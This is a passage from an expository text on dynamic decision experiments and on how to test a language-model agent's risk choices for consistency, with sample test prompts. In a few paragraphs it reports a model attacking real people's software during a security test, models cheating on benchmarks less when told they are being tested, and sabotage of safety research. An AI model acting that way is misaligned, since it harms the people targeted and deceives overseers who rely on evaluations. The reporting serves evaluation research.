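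At each of four points in the main version of the task, a student could stop and take 4 cents or pay 1 cent to go on. After each payment, a spinner let the student continue with probability 0.84, so a student who always paid reached the end about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). There the student chose between 50 cents and a gamble with equal chances of winning $1.20 and having to do between 10 and 50 additions of two-digit numbers. Each student played 30 trials, ten of each kind, and faced every level of punishment twice in each kind. At least 15 trials separated the two choices in a pair, which made it hard to remember the first.

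A later experiment with 49 Indiana students used larger amounts. The sure thing was between $7 and $11, and the gamble gave an even chance of winning an unspecified amount above or below it. The students learned nothing about their winnings until the end, when the computer set their pay by averaging six randomly drawn trials. This removed a difference in waiting time from the earlier experiments, where the result of a planned choice came about a minute after the decision and the result of a final choice came within seconds.

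The table gives the share of trials on which students chose the gamble. Its first two rows combine data from the main version and a variant in which students planned and chose within one trial.

| Students | Isolated (Problem 1) | Final (Problem 2) | Planned (Problem 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue, additions as punishment | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| Indiana, additions as punishment | 43% | 48% | 56% |
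| Indiana, larger amounts | 44% | 50% | 61% |

At Indiana, planned choices favored the gamble more than isolated ones did, by 13 and 17 points, close to the 19 points in the 1998 experiment. The reversal was clearest at moderate stakes. When the alternative was a guaranteed $9, 55% of planned choices were for the gamble, but only 38% of final ones were. At Purdue, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

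The separability gaps at Indiana were 5 and 6 points, and neither was statistically significant. They are also hard to interpret because students made a final choice only if they had kept paying to go on, and those who disliked the gamble had more reason to take the 4 cents and leave. The students who remained may have liked gambling more, which would raise the final share even if the earlier stages had no effect on anyone.

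### How often people contradict themselves anyway

People often answer the same question differently when it comes up again. Busemeyer and colleagues measured this by repeating trials, and counted a requirement as violated only if answers to the two choices it compares differed more often than answers to the same choice presented twice. These are the rates for the students whose paired choices always came on separate trials.

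| Pair of choices | Purdue | Indiana, additions | Indiana, larger amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of choice twice | 18–26% | 28–32% | 20–29% |
| Isolated and final | 23% | 32% | 31% |
| Planned and final | 31% | 45% | 37% |
| Planned and isolated | 33% | 44% | 40% |

Over all the experiments, students' isolated and final choices differed only 1 percentage point more often than their choices in identical problems. The excess was 8 points for planned and final choices and 10 for planned and isolated ones, and both of these excesses were statistically significant in all three sets of students. The tests treat every pair of choices as independent, although each student contributed several pairs, so they somewhat overstate the certainty of the results.

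The net gap between plans and final choices can miss inconsistency because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Among the Purdue students who switched, 48% went from the gamble to the sure thing and 52% went the other way, so the average barely changed. Yet switches were more frequent than random changes of mind would explain. At Indiana, 65% of the switches went from a planned gamble to the sure thing.

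In the one-trial variant, students stated a plan at the start and chose again if they reached the end. The computer then followed one of the two decisions at random. This comes closer to testing plan consistency, because students could easily remember their plan and were free to depart from it. Indiana students departed from it 27% of the time, compared with 19% when they only stated a plan twice. For Purdue students, the rates were 23% and 22%. These figures are based on only 152 pairs of plans and final choices, and some of the remaining departures may be ordinary wavering.

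All of these experiments paid for many trials, despite the single-task argument against doing so. In the experiment with larger amounts, the random draw put a risk after every choice, including the isolated ones. If students had treated the session as one decision tree, their isolated choices should have resembled their planned ones. The two still differed by 17 points, so the payment scheme probably did not cause the difference, though it may have reduced it.

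### Why people might choose differently in advance

Busemeyer and colleagues explain their results with decision field theory, a psychological model in which people pay more attention to consequences as they get closer to them. Attention to a possible punishment usually grows faster than attention to a reward. If *a* is the weight on money and *b* the weight on the punishment, the pull of the gamble over the sure thing is

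0.5 × *a* × *u*(prize) − 0.5 × *b* × *u*(punishment) − *a* × *u*(sure thing)

where *u* measures how much each consequence matters to the person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize matters 1.2, the punishment 0.3 and the sure thing 0.5. At the end of the tree both weights are 1, the pull is 0.6 − 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.05, and the person takes the sure thing. At the start, with *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.2, it is 0.48 − 0.03 − 0.4 = +0.05, and the person commits to the gamble.

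The model also predicts that isolated and final choices will match, because the person directly faces the consequences in both, and this fits the data well. Its account of the direction of the timing gap is less convincing. If attention to rewards grows faster than attention to punishments, the model predicts a shift toward the gamble, and if both grow equally, it predicts weaker preferences in advance. The researchers use the equal case to fit the Purdue students' choices, but they could select that case only after seeing the results.

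Cubitt and colleagues suggested that people find it hard to predict what they will want later, but people may instead dislike deciding early. Hey and Paradiso had 40 students bid for the right to play three versions of the same problem. The students bid between 42% and 48% less for the version that required an advance plan than for the version that let them choose on arrival. Their bids for the staged version and for plain lotteries did not differ significantly. A sophisticated agent should pay at least as much to commit, since it can commit to whatever it would have done anyway. But as Hey and Paradiso note, bids and choices measure different things, since someone may dislike having to plan and still choose the same option.

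### Cancelling inside one person

In *When Allais meets Ulysses*, the economists Antoine Nebout and Dimitri Dubois (2014) also had the same subjects answer the different versions of a problem. They tested the independence axiom together with dynamic consistency, consequentialism (separability) and reduction of compound lotteries. More than a quarter of their subjects satisfied the independence axiom but violated two of the dynamic requirements.

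This repeats the invented example within a single person. With two options and three links between the ends of the chain, someone who finishes on the option she started with has switched either twice or not at all. Both kinds of people pass a test of the independence axiom alone.

Some of these double violations must be noise. A subject whose preference never changed, but who had a 17% chance of picking the wrong option on each of four choices, would answer a repeated question differently 28% of the time, much like the Indiana students. She would also show two violations with independence intact about 24% of the time. A subject who tossed a coin for every choice would do so 37.5% of the time. A figure of just over a quarter is therefore weak evidence of real double violations unless the researcher knows how noisy the subjects are.

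Nebout and Dubois varied the probabilities and the prizes across problems. They found that violations of reduction and dynamic consistency depended on the level of the probabilities, while violations of consequentialism depended on the size of the prizes. A constant rate of mistakes would not produce this difference between the requirements. However, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so error could still explain part of the pattern.

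### Where the results clash

All three studies found that people choose differently in advance than on arrival, but the direction of the difference varied. The 1998 subjects and the Indiana students gambled more when they committed in advance, while the Purdue students gambled slightly less. The Purdue group was mostly graduate students and people in engineering, science or management, and it liked the gamble better throughout, so the direction may depend on who takes part and how attractive they find the gamble.

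The 38% and 57% also conflict with the 1981 experiment, which found no difference between isolated and planned choices. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that their five-stage trees put more distance between plan and consequence than the two-stage problems of 1981. That cannot explain the 1998 result, which came from two-stage problems and very similar methods. Chance may partly explain the conflict, since the 19-point difference was only marginally significant. The task may also matter. *Dynamic decision-making under uncertainty* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) used accumulator gambles designed to bring out the hope and fear of real risk-taking. Its results also contradicted the standard theory, but they cast doubt on how general the effects from earlier designs are.

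The first two studies and the later test at Nottingham found no significant violation of separability. Nebout and Dubois did find violations, and so did Ruiz Martos (2017), in *Individual Dynamic Choice Behaviour and the Common Consequence Effect*. In common ratio problems, a person who loses the preliminary risk always gets nothing. Ruiz Martos varied this forgone prize, the amount the person would have received by losing. Separability and dynamic consistency both failed, depending on the forgone prize, while reduction held. An experiment in which losers always get nothing cannot detect this dependence, however many people take part.

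## Running the experiment on a language model agent

Cubitt and colleagues needed 377 people and 26 sessions at Nottingham to collect 144 choices, because most of those who faced the squares lost and so made no choice. Testing a language model avoids most of this work. The same model can also answer each of the five problems with no memory of the others, which a human subject can't do. But £8 is not a real incentive for a model, it can easily multiply probabilities, and its training data may include descriptions of the experiment.

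### A fresh context for every choice

When an evaluator starts a new context, the model receives no text from earlier runs. Each problem is then the whole decision tree, as in the single-task design. If the agent keeps notes in files, the evaluator must also empty them.

Running a model in a hundred fresh contexts tests the same subject a hundred times. If half of a group of students gamble, half of them may firmly prefer the gamble, or each student may waver. If one model gambles in half of its runs on the same prompt, the only possible explanation is wavering. The wavering arises because the software draws each next word at random from the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely words. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely word, so a slight leaning toward the gamble can look like a firm preference.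 The evaluator needs a higher temperature, or many rewordings of the prompt, to see how strong the preference is.

### Forking

Forking means copying an agent's state at one point and continuing the copies under different conditions. In the Nottingham tree, an evaluator can let the agent pick a square, save the state, and continue one copy with a green square and another with a black one. In a human study, researchers can observe each participant only on the branch that occurred. Cubitt and colleagues asked the losers what they would have chosen and why, but left the losers' reasons out of the analysis because people may predict their own choices badly.

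An evaluator can turn every square green without affecting a bare model's results, even though this seems to break the promise of a 0.25 chance. The model's choice depends only on the text it has received, and that text is the same whether the green square was forced or drawn by chance. Drawing honestly and discarding the losing runs would give the same choices but require four times as many runs.

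Forking works less well at a choice point, such as the early exits in the experiments by Busemeyer and colleagues. An evaluator could move every copy of an agent past the exit, but only by adding a move the agent did not make to its record. The copy might detect that this move does not fit its earlier reasoning. Chance points avoid this problem because the agent does not control them.

Developers already fork agents for other purposes. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) does so to produce training data on tool use. At up to 10 points in a run, it samples two alternatives to the agent's decision and carries out each from the same recorded state, with the same text visible to the model. The temperature is 1.0 at the fork and 0 afterwards, to limit the effect of later randomness on the comparison. This gives at most 21 complete runs, including the original. A consistency test varies what happened to the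 agent instead of what the agent decided, but it also has to restore a saved state, which must include files, tools and any remaining budget as well as the conversation.

In *Second Thought* (2026), every branch receives the same snapshot of the conversation, followed by its own short instruction. An evaluator can use this setup to question an agent without affecting the original run, by forking a copy just after the choice, asking the copy what it thinks the task is for, and then discarding it.

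The decision tree should determine where to fork. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) instead uses a language model to find the turn at which a different user message would probably change the agent's behavior most. This is a good way to find varied failures, but it would exaggerate a gap because it selects turns where the agent is most easily swayed.

### Lived, summarised and erased history

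The evaluator also decides how much of the past the agent still has in front of it.

- A lived history is the full record, with the agent's pick, the green square and whatever the agent wrote along the way.
- A summarised history is a sentence or two stating that the agent picked one of eight squares, six of which lost, and got through.
- An erased history leaves only the choice itself, which is Problem 1.

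Comparing runs with a lived history to runs with an erased one tests separability. Runs with a summarised history help to locate the cause of any difference. Suppose the agent gambles in 50% of runs with an erased history, 50% with a summarised one and 35% with a lived one (the numbers are invented). Then knowing about the past risk made no difference, and something that only the full record contains must have caused the drop to 35%.

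The most likely cause is the agent's own reasoning. While picking a square, a model that reasons in writing may already work out which option it would take, then repeat that answer after the green square. The evaluator can check this by running another version that keeps the pick and its result but deletes the reasoning. A summary written by the agent can contain the same reasoning, so the evaluator should write the summary unless the test is of the agent's own summarising.

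Among the Nottingham students, 27 of 48 gambled with no squares, 24 of 50 after one pick and 24 of 46 after six picks with the same overall chance of survival. Only 4 of the 144 mentioned the past when explaining their choice, including one who did not believe they were lucky enough "to get it right twice". An evaluator can also count such remarks in a model's written reasoning, though a model's history may influence it without the model mentioning it.

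### The five problems as prompts

The prompts below put the running example into words. K is the sure thing and M is the gamble.

| Problem | Text for the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Choose K or M. K pays £8 for certain. M pays £14 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. |
| 2 | Pick a square from 1 to 8. Six of them lose, so you have a 0.25 chance of going on. If you lose, the task ends and you get nothing. If you go on, you will choose K or M. K pays £8 for certain. M pays £14 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. *[After a winning pick]* You go on. Choose K or M. *[The descriptions of K and M again]* |
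| 3 | You will pick a square from 1 to 8. Six of them lose, so you have a 0.25 chance of going on. If you lose, the task ends and you get nothing. If you go on, you will receive K or M. K pays £8 for certain. M pays £14 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. Choose K or M now. You cannot change your choice later. |
| 4 | Choose K or M. Each begins with a draw that goes on with probability 0.25 and otherwise pays nothing. If the draw goes on, K pays £8 for certain, and M pays £14 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. |
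| 5 | Choose K or M. K pays £8 with probability 0.25 and nothing with probability 0.75. M pays £14 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. |

The versions must use the same payoffs and probabilities and present them in the same format. If Problem 3 mentioned only "six of eight squares" and Problem 4 only "0.25", a model that handles decimals better than counts would show a frame gap. The prompts for Problems 2 and 3 therefore give both counts and decimals.

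The model must also have the same relevant information each time it chooses. Problem 2 repeats the descriptions of K and M after the pick so that they are as close to the decision as in Problem 1. The labels should carry no meaning, since a word like "safe" is itself a recommendation. The evaluator should also vary which option comes first, as Cubitt and colleagues did on their screens.

Context length is harder to equalize because Problem 2 takes two steps and more than twice as many words as Problem 1. The evaluator can add a second version of Problem 1 in which the model picks a square that has no effect and then makes its choice. If the two versions of Problem 1 give different results, an extra step affects the model's choices even when it carries no risk, and the longer version is the right one to compare with Problem 2. The model should also be allowed the same amount of written reasoning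 at every choice.

### The same problems as a job with tools

A question about squares and pounds looks like an exam, but an agent could face a choice with the same structure while processing a backlog of customer records on a shared machine. Suppose it has 10 units of computing, which expire when the job ends. Method K uses 6 units and always completes 8 records. Method M uses all 10 and completes 14 records with probability 0.8 and none otherwise. Neither method leaves enough for a second run. A lottery selects a quarter of all jobs to run on the machine, and the other jobs complete no records.

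| Problem | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Runs K or M on a machine that has already admitted the job |
| 2 | Asks for admission and, if the machine admits the job, runs K or M |
| 3 | Names K or M in its request, and the machine runs that method if it admits the job |
| 4 | Submits one of two job plans, each of which lists the admission lottery and what follows |
| 5 | Submits one of two job plans that list only overall chances, 0.25 of completing 8 records or 0.2 of completing 14 |

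Small details can spoil the match. If the agent could save unused units for later, K would be worth more than 8 records. If asking for admission used a unit, the agent in Problem 2 would reach the choice with 9 units and would not have enough to run M. The agent must also know that admission is a pure lottery. Otherwise it could reasonably take admission as a sign that the machine is quiet and that M will run well.

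*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) gives agents purchasing, scheduling and pricing tasks to carry out through tools. Some tools return information, such as past prices, and others take an action, such as setting new ones. The tasks are simple enough that the researchers can calculate the best action. A consistency test needs tasks that are just as simple. Its log should also show which information the agent looked up, because an agent that checks M's success rate in one version but not in another is choosing with different information. Agents may also try a third option, such as splitting the backlog or running M again after it fails. The evaluator should block these moves or count them separately.

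### Payoffs that the model does not receive

The Nottingham students kept whatever they won, but a model's prize is either hypothetical or belongs to somebody else. Hypothetical prizes don't necessarily invalidate a test with people. Cubitt and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which real and imaginary money gave the same qualitative results on the common ratio effect. But a student who imagines winning £8 knows what she could buy with it, while a model's answer may only reflect what people tend to say about such choices.

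Giving the prize to a user, as in the records job, makes the choice resemble the agent's real work, but the model must then estimate how much risk the user would accept. It may predict that a user who can have 8 records for certain would take them, while one who faces long odds would rather try for 14. Its choices would then look like a common ratio effect in its own preferences, even though they reflect its prediction of the user's preferences.

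It is better to describe the user identically in every version without fully stating what the user wants, because a full statement would leave the model nothing to choose. An instruction to maximize the average number of records makes M correct in all five problems, and a user who needs at least 8 records should always get K. If the choice is left open, a gap between versions means that the model attributed different wishes to the same person, which the user would have reason to mind.

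Another remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* used it to give an open model a chosen degree of risk aversion, and the model's choices matched the target closely. An evaluator could instill a known preference this way and test whether it persists across the squares. The result would describe the altered model and might not hold for the original.

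A model may not believe that the user exists. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A model told that a real user needs the records might similarly not believe it.

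### When arithmetic decides every choice

The gamble is worth £11.20 on average against £8 in Problem 1, and £2.80 against £2 in Problem 5. A model that calculates these averages and picks the higher one gambles every time, so all four gaps are zero. It satisfies all the requirements, because maximizing average winnings is a form of expected utility. But a model that just picks the larger prize produces the same gaps, and neither result shows what would happen if the model's choices depended on risk.

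*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that every model it evaluated was risk averse. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put six questions about preferences to several generations of models, most now long out of date. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. The human answers violated expected utility theory, so the more advanced models departed further from the theory. Newer models may behave differently, so an evaluator has to measure each one.

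The remedy is to include choices on which the model is nearly indifferent. The evaluator runs Problem 1 with different sure amounts, say from £6 to £12, finds the amount at which the model gambles about half the time, and uses that amount in all five problems. The Nottingham prizes happened to produce a nearly even split, with 75 of the 144 people gambling, so the experiment could have detected a shift in either direction.

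The size of the cut in the probabilities also matters. In the unpaid questions at Nottingham, 53% of people preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a certain £8. The share was still 53% when the experimenters halved both probabilities, but rose to 88% when they divided them by 20. An evaluator who only halved the probabilities would have found no common ratio effect.

A published estimate of a model's risk aversion can suggest where to start the search for the point of indifference, but it cannot replace that search. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* described each option by its average return and its standard deviation, a measure of spread. An agent might score each option as its average minus 0.07 times the square of its standard deviation. In Problem 1, the gamble then scores 11.2 − 0.07 × 31.36 ≈ 9.0, which beats the score of 8 for the certain £8. In Problem 5, the gamble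 scores 2.8 − 0.07 × 31.36 ≈ 0.6 and the chance of £8 scores 2 − 0.07 × 12 ≈ 1.2, so the agent switches to the chance of £8. This is the reverse of the common ratio effect, and it comes from a rule that looks sensible when the options are investments.

Choices near indifference are also partly random, and *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* explains that this randomness biases paired choices against expected utility. The bias disappears at exact indifference, because an expected utility agent that is indifferent in Problem 1 is indifferent in all five problems and gambles half the time in each. However, incidental wording also changes the share of gambles chosen most at exact indifference.

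Some models may have no such region and switch abruptly once the sure amount passes £11.20. For these models, the evaluator can use outcomes that have no common unit, as Busemeyer and colleagues did when they set money against doing additions.

Fish and colleagues measure how a model trades off competing goals, and they also test whether it can do the same task when it has one clear goal. Another useful control here, then, is to run all five problems with the instruction to maximize the average. A model that fails Problem 4 under that instruction probably cannot combine 0.25 with 0.8, so its reduction gap may be an arithmetic mistake.

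### Recognizing the textbook and suspecting a test

Many textbooks include common ratio problems along with the approved answer, so a model may recognize the problem and repeat that answer. Changing the amounts makes recognition a little less likely, and changing the setting, as in the records job, helps more. A model can still recognize the problem from its two options with exact probabilities. An evaluator can measure the effect of recognition by naming the classic experiment in some prompts, as a study of sunk costs has done.

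A model can also suspect that it is being tested without recognizing this particular experiment. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the same model. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about which way those choices moved, or how far.

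Other experiments suggest that a model's response to being tested depends on what it thinks the test is about. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found no significant change when they told agents only that they were being evaluated. Naming the correct objective or a wrong one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions. In a tentative test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The two results may be compatible, because the added line also hints at the test's objective.

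A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort a gap when one problem looks more like a test than another, as the bare lotteries of Problem 5 may look beside the squares. If suspicion makes the model 10 points more cautious in all five problems, every gap stays the same. The evaluator can fork a copy of the model after each choice, ask it what the task seemed to be for, and compare the answers across problems. The evaluator can also add the same statement of purpose to all five prompts and see whether the gaps change. The copies' answers are only weak evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

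In a fresh context, a model that sees only Problem 2 cannot match its answer to one it gave elsewhere, though it can still guess that the right answer ignores the squares. Matching is easier in a test of plan consistency, because the plan and the later choice usually appear in the same context.

More realistic settings should make suspicion less likely to arise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants within an AI lab, and UK AISI built a tool that simulates realistic deployments. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations with the identifying details removed. But users seldom state exact probabilities, and an evaluator needs them to show that two versions of a problem are equivalent, so the records job is a compromise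 between realism and control.

### The bare model and the whole agent

A test of the bare model uses only the prompts. A working agent adds instructions, a memory and often a planner, and each can create or close a gap. If a planner writes "use M if admitted" to a file and shows it to the model again after admission, the agent may be resolute even though the bare model would have switched to K. A memory that compresses old steps replaces a lived history with a summarised one. In the benchmark by Fish and colleagues, each period is a separate chat session, and the agent carries information forward through notes and stored records.

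Bini and colleagues asked models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility, and this modestly reduced their biases. A company that puts a similar line in its agent's instructions may get different gaps than it would from the model without that line.

The evaluator should therefore run the five problems on the bare model first, and then add the instructions, the memory and the planner one at a time. If a timing gap disappears when the planner is added, the planner probably closed it. The evaluator should also test the complete agent, because the parts can interact. For example, a planner is of little use if the agent's memory drops the plan. Someone deciding whether to use the agent needs the result for the complete agent, while a developer trying to fix it needs to know which part caused the gap.

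The comparisons below apply to either one.

| Requirement | Versions to compare | What changes | Other causes to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan consistency | A plan stated before the squares, which does not bind, and the free choice after them | Whether the agent is planning or acting | The agent copies its plan from the context |
| Separability | Problem 1 (erased history) and Problem 2 (lived history) | Whether the agent has survived a risk | A longer context or earlier reasoning |
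| Timing independence (here also normal-form equivalence) | Problems 2 and 3 | Whether the agent decides after the risk or commits before it | An extra step and a second round of reasoning in Problem 2 |
| Frame independence | Problems 3 and 4 | Whether the agent sees a tree or two staged lotteries | Different wording |
| Reduction of compound lotteries | Problems 4 and 5 | Whether the risk comes in two draws or one | Errors in multiplication |

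## Telling inconsistency from random choice

Suppose an agent takes the £8 in Problem 2 and commits to the gamble in Problem 3. This may violate timing independence, but the agent might also have given two different answers if it had faced Problem 2 twice. If it gambles with probability *p* each time, independently, its two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), since either answer can come first. That is 50% when *p* is 0.5 and still 18% when *p* is 0.9.

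Hey and Lotito estimate that people change their answer to a repeated question roughly 25–35% of the time, which corresponds to a *p* between about 0.77 and 0.85. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) found a lower rate in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*. Their 155 participants chose between the same 47 pairs of gambles four times, and two answers to the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time. Answers agreed more often when the gambles' expected values were further apart, but changing the order of the questions had no effect. With practice, participants became more consistent and their choices increasingly fitted simple rules, but they came no closer to maximizing expected value. A model could be perfectly consistent on exact repeats just by always picking the first option listed.

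When every run starts in a fresh context, the evaluator should compare how often the model gambles in each problem, because pairing up answers adds nothing. If a model gambles half the time in both problems, half of all pairs disagree even though the frequencies are equal. If it gambles 90% of the time in one problem and 70% in the other, only 34% of pairs disagree, but the frequencies differ by 20 percentage points. Disagreement within a pair is informative when both answers come from the same run, as a plan and a later choice do, because the first answer can then influence the second.

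### Noise that imitates a common ratio effect

Randomness can also change the frequencies themselves. In a common model of noisy choice, the logistic model, an agent takes the safe option with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*s*))

where *d* is the utility advantage of the safe option and *s* is the amount of noise. Suppose the agent has expected utility preferences and values the £8 at 0.9, with £14 at 1 and nothing at 0. In Problem 1 the safe option is ahead by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If *s* is 0.05, *d*/*s* is 2 and the agent takes the £8 88% of the time. In Problem 5 both values are a quarter as large, so the advantage is 0.025, *d*/*s* is 0.5 and the agent takes the safe option only 62% of the time. It now gambles 26 points more often, although its preferences have not changed. If it had preferred the gamble, the same noise would have produced the reverse pattern.

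This noise can look like a failure of timing independence. For an agent that values its options from the start, the advantage is already smaller in Problem 3, so the whole 26-point difference appears between Problems 2 and 3. In the 1998 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, 38% gambled in Problem 1 and 57% in Problem 3. Logistic noise moves one agent's frequency toward 50% but not past it, so it could account for a rise from 38% to just under 50%. The Problem 3 group had 51 people, so 57% is only about one standard error above 50%. Noise may therefore explain much of the difference between Problems 1 and 3.

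Other kinds of noise don't have this effect. If the agent's taste varies, so that it values the £8 at 0.9 on one occasion and 0.7 on another, dividing both options' values by four never changes which option is worth more. The agent then takes the safe option equally often in every problem. Economists call this random expected utility.

The logistic formula applies literally to language models. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and the software draws a token at random according to those scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that this draw follows the same formula, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as *s*. Only a test can show whether a model's logits move closer together when the evaluator scales down the probabilities.

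### Choices or valuations

Economists disagree about how much of the human common ratio effect is noise. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tested for a common ratio preference with valuations instead of choices. With the Nottingham prizes, they would ask which sure amount is as good as a 0.8 chance of £14, and which amount at probability 0.25 is as good as a 0.2 chance of £14. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. In an online experiment with 900 people, they found no systematic common ratio preference. They also gave the same people ordinary choices, and showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect in people without the preference.

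*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) argues that valuations have their own bias. If noise affects utility, the agent has to convert a noisy utility back into money, and the conversion distorts the average valuation unless the agent is risk neutral. The paper proves that an expected utility agent with a suitable risk attitude and suitable noise can report any pair of average valuations.

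The paper recommends a stricter test based on choices, in which the experimenter counts a common ratio effect only if the majority switches from the safe option in the first problem to the risky one in the second. By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases. Part of the difference between the two collections may come from the amounts on offer. In the paper's simulation of an agent with genuine common ratio preferences, the agent's preference reversed in only 10.5% of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities.

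The majority test works best for a single decision maker, such as one model answering one prompt. In a pool of different people or models, the majority choice can change even though every member has expected utility preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 people behave like the noisy agent above, and the other 40 like the gamble so much that noise never changes their choice. The share taking the safe option falls from 53% to 37%, so the majority switches from the safe option to the gamble.

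*Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, avoids this problem by studying each person separately. The 115 participants faced each pair of lotteries 11 times, and chose the same option every time in only 42% of cases. The researchers also timed each answer, because people decide more slowly when two options are close in value. For each person and pair, they counted the person's safe and risky choices made within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If the safe choices outnumber the risky ones at every cutoff, every model in a very broad class that fits the data must rank the safe option higher, whatever the form of the noise.

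This method identified a preference in about 89% of cases. In the three common ratio problems, 52–65% of the people it could classify preferred the risky option when both probabilities were low, but only 9–14% did when the safe option was certain. This is strong evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan and colleagues, 2026) has since reported further patterns that the leading alternatives to expected utility do not explain. The remaining dispute is mostly about which prizes and probabilities produce the effect.

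Response times don't help with a model that answers in one token, since it does the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one. The length of a model's written reasoning might work instead, but an evaluator would first have to show that it increases as the options get closer in value.

A more practical method is to find the sure amount that makes the agent indifferent in each problem, not just in Problem 1. Suppose a noisy expected utility agent is risk-neutral, so it values the gamble at £11.20, and *s* is still 0.05.

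| Sure amount | Takes the safe option in Problem 1 | Takes the safe option in Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | 15% | 39% |
| £11.20 | 50% | 50% |
| £12.40 | 85% | 61% |

Noise flattens the second column of percentages, but both columns still reach 50% at the same amount. An agent with a real common ratio preference reaches 50% at a lower amount in Problem 1 than in Problem 5. The evaluator should infer this amount from repeated choices rather than ask the model to name it. People's stated prices often conflict with their choices, but Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) found in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that values inferred from repeated choices mostly agree with what people choose.

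### Position bias and wording

In July 2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reported how well 12 models satisfied six axioms of rational choice. A score of 1 means the model satisfied the axiom completely. Each question offered two or three portfolios. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the scores may not hold for agents that reason at length before acting.

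| Axiom | What the model has to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the listed letters | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favor a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favor A over C if it favors A over B and B over C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
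| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models ranked portfolios sensibly, but the way the question presented the portfolios affected their choices. The reflexivity score compares the probabilities of choosing each of two identical portfolios. It is 1 minus the ratio of their difference to their sum, so a score of 0.836 means a 58–42 split, and a score of 0 means the model always picks the same letter. In the last row, a score of 0.122 means that adding a useless third option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. An evaluator who offers "neither" in only one version of a problem could therefore create a gap between the two versions.

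The study's data on seven open-weight models suggest that position bias can do economic harm. The study concludes that it does none, because the bias appears when the portfolios are the same and either letter leads to the same result. The researchers showed each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of pairs where the portfolios were about equally good. Position therefore matters most when a model finds the options nearly equal, and a consistency test needs such options.

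Written reasoning did not remove the bias. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias equivalent to a 54–46 split between identical options. When the researchers told it to explain its choice before answering, the bias grew to about 93–7. The bias also grew in two of the other three models tested this way, and in the third it switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. Wording also had large effects. Replacing full sentences with a compact list reduced the estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion by a factor of 60.

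Testers usually reverse the order of the options in half of the runs. This stops position bias from creating a false gap between versions, but a strong bias can still hide a real one. Suppose a model favors the safe option by 2 logits in one version and 0.5 in another. Without position bias, it would choose that option 88% and 62% of the time at temperature 1. If being listed first adds 5 logits to an option, the model nearly always picks the first one. Averaged over both orders, it takes the safe option 52% of the time in one version and 50% in the other, so the gap shrinks from 26 points to 2.

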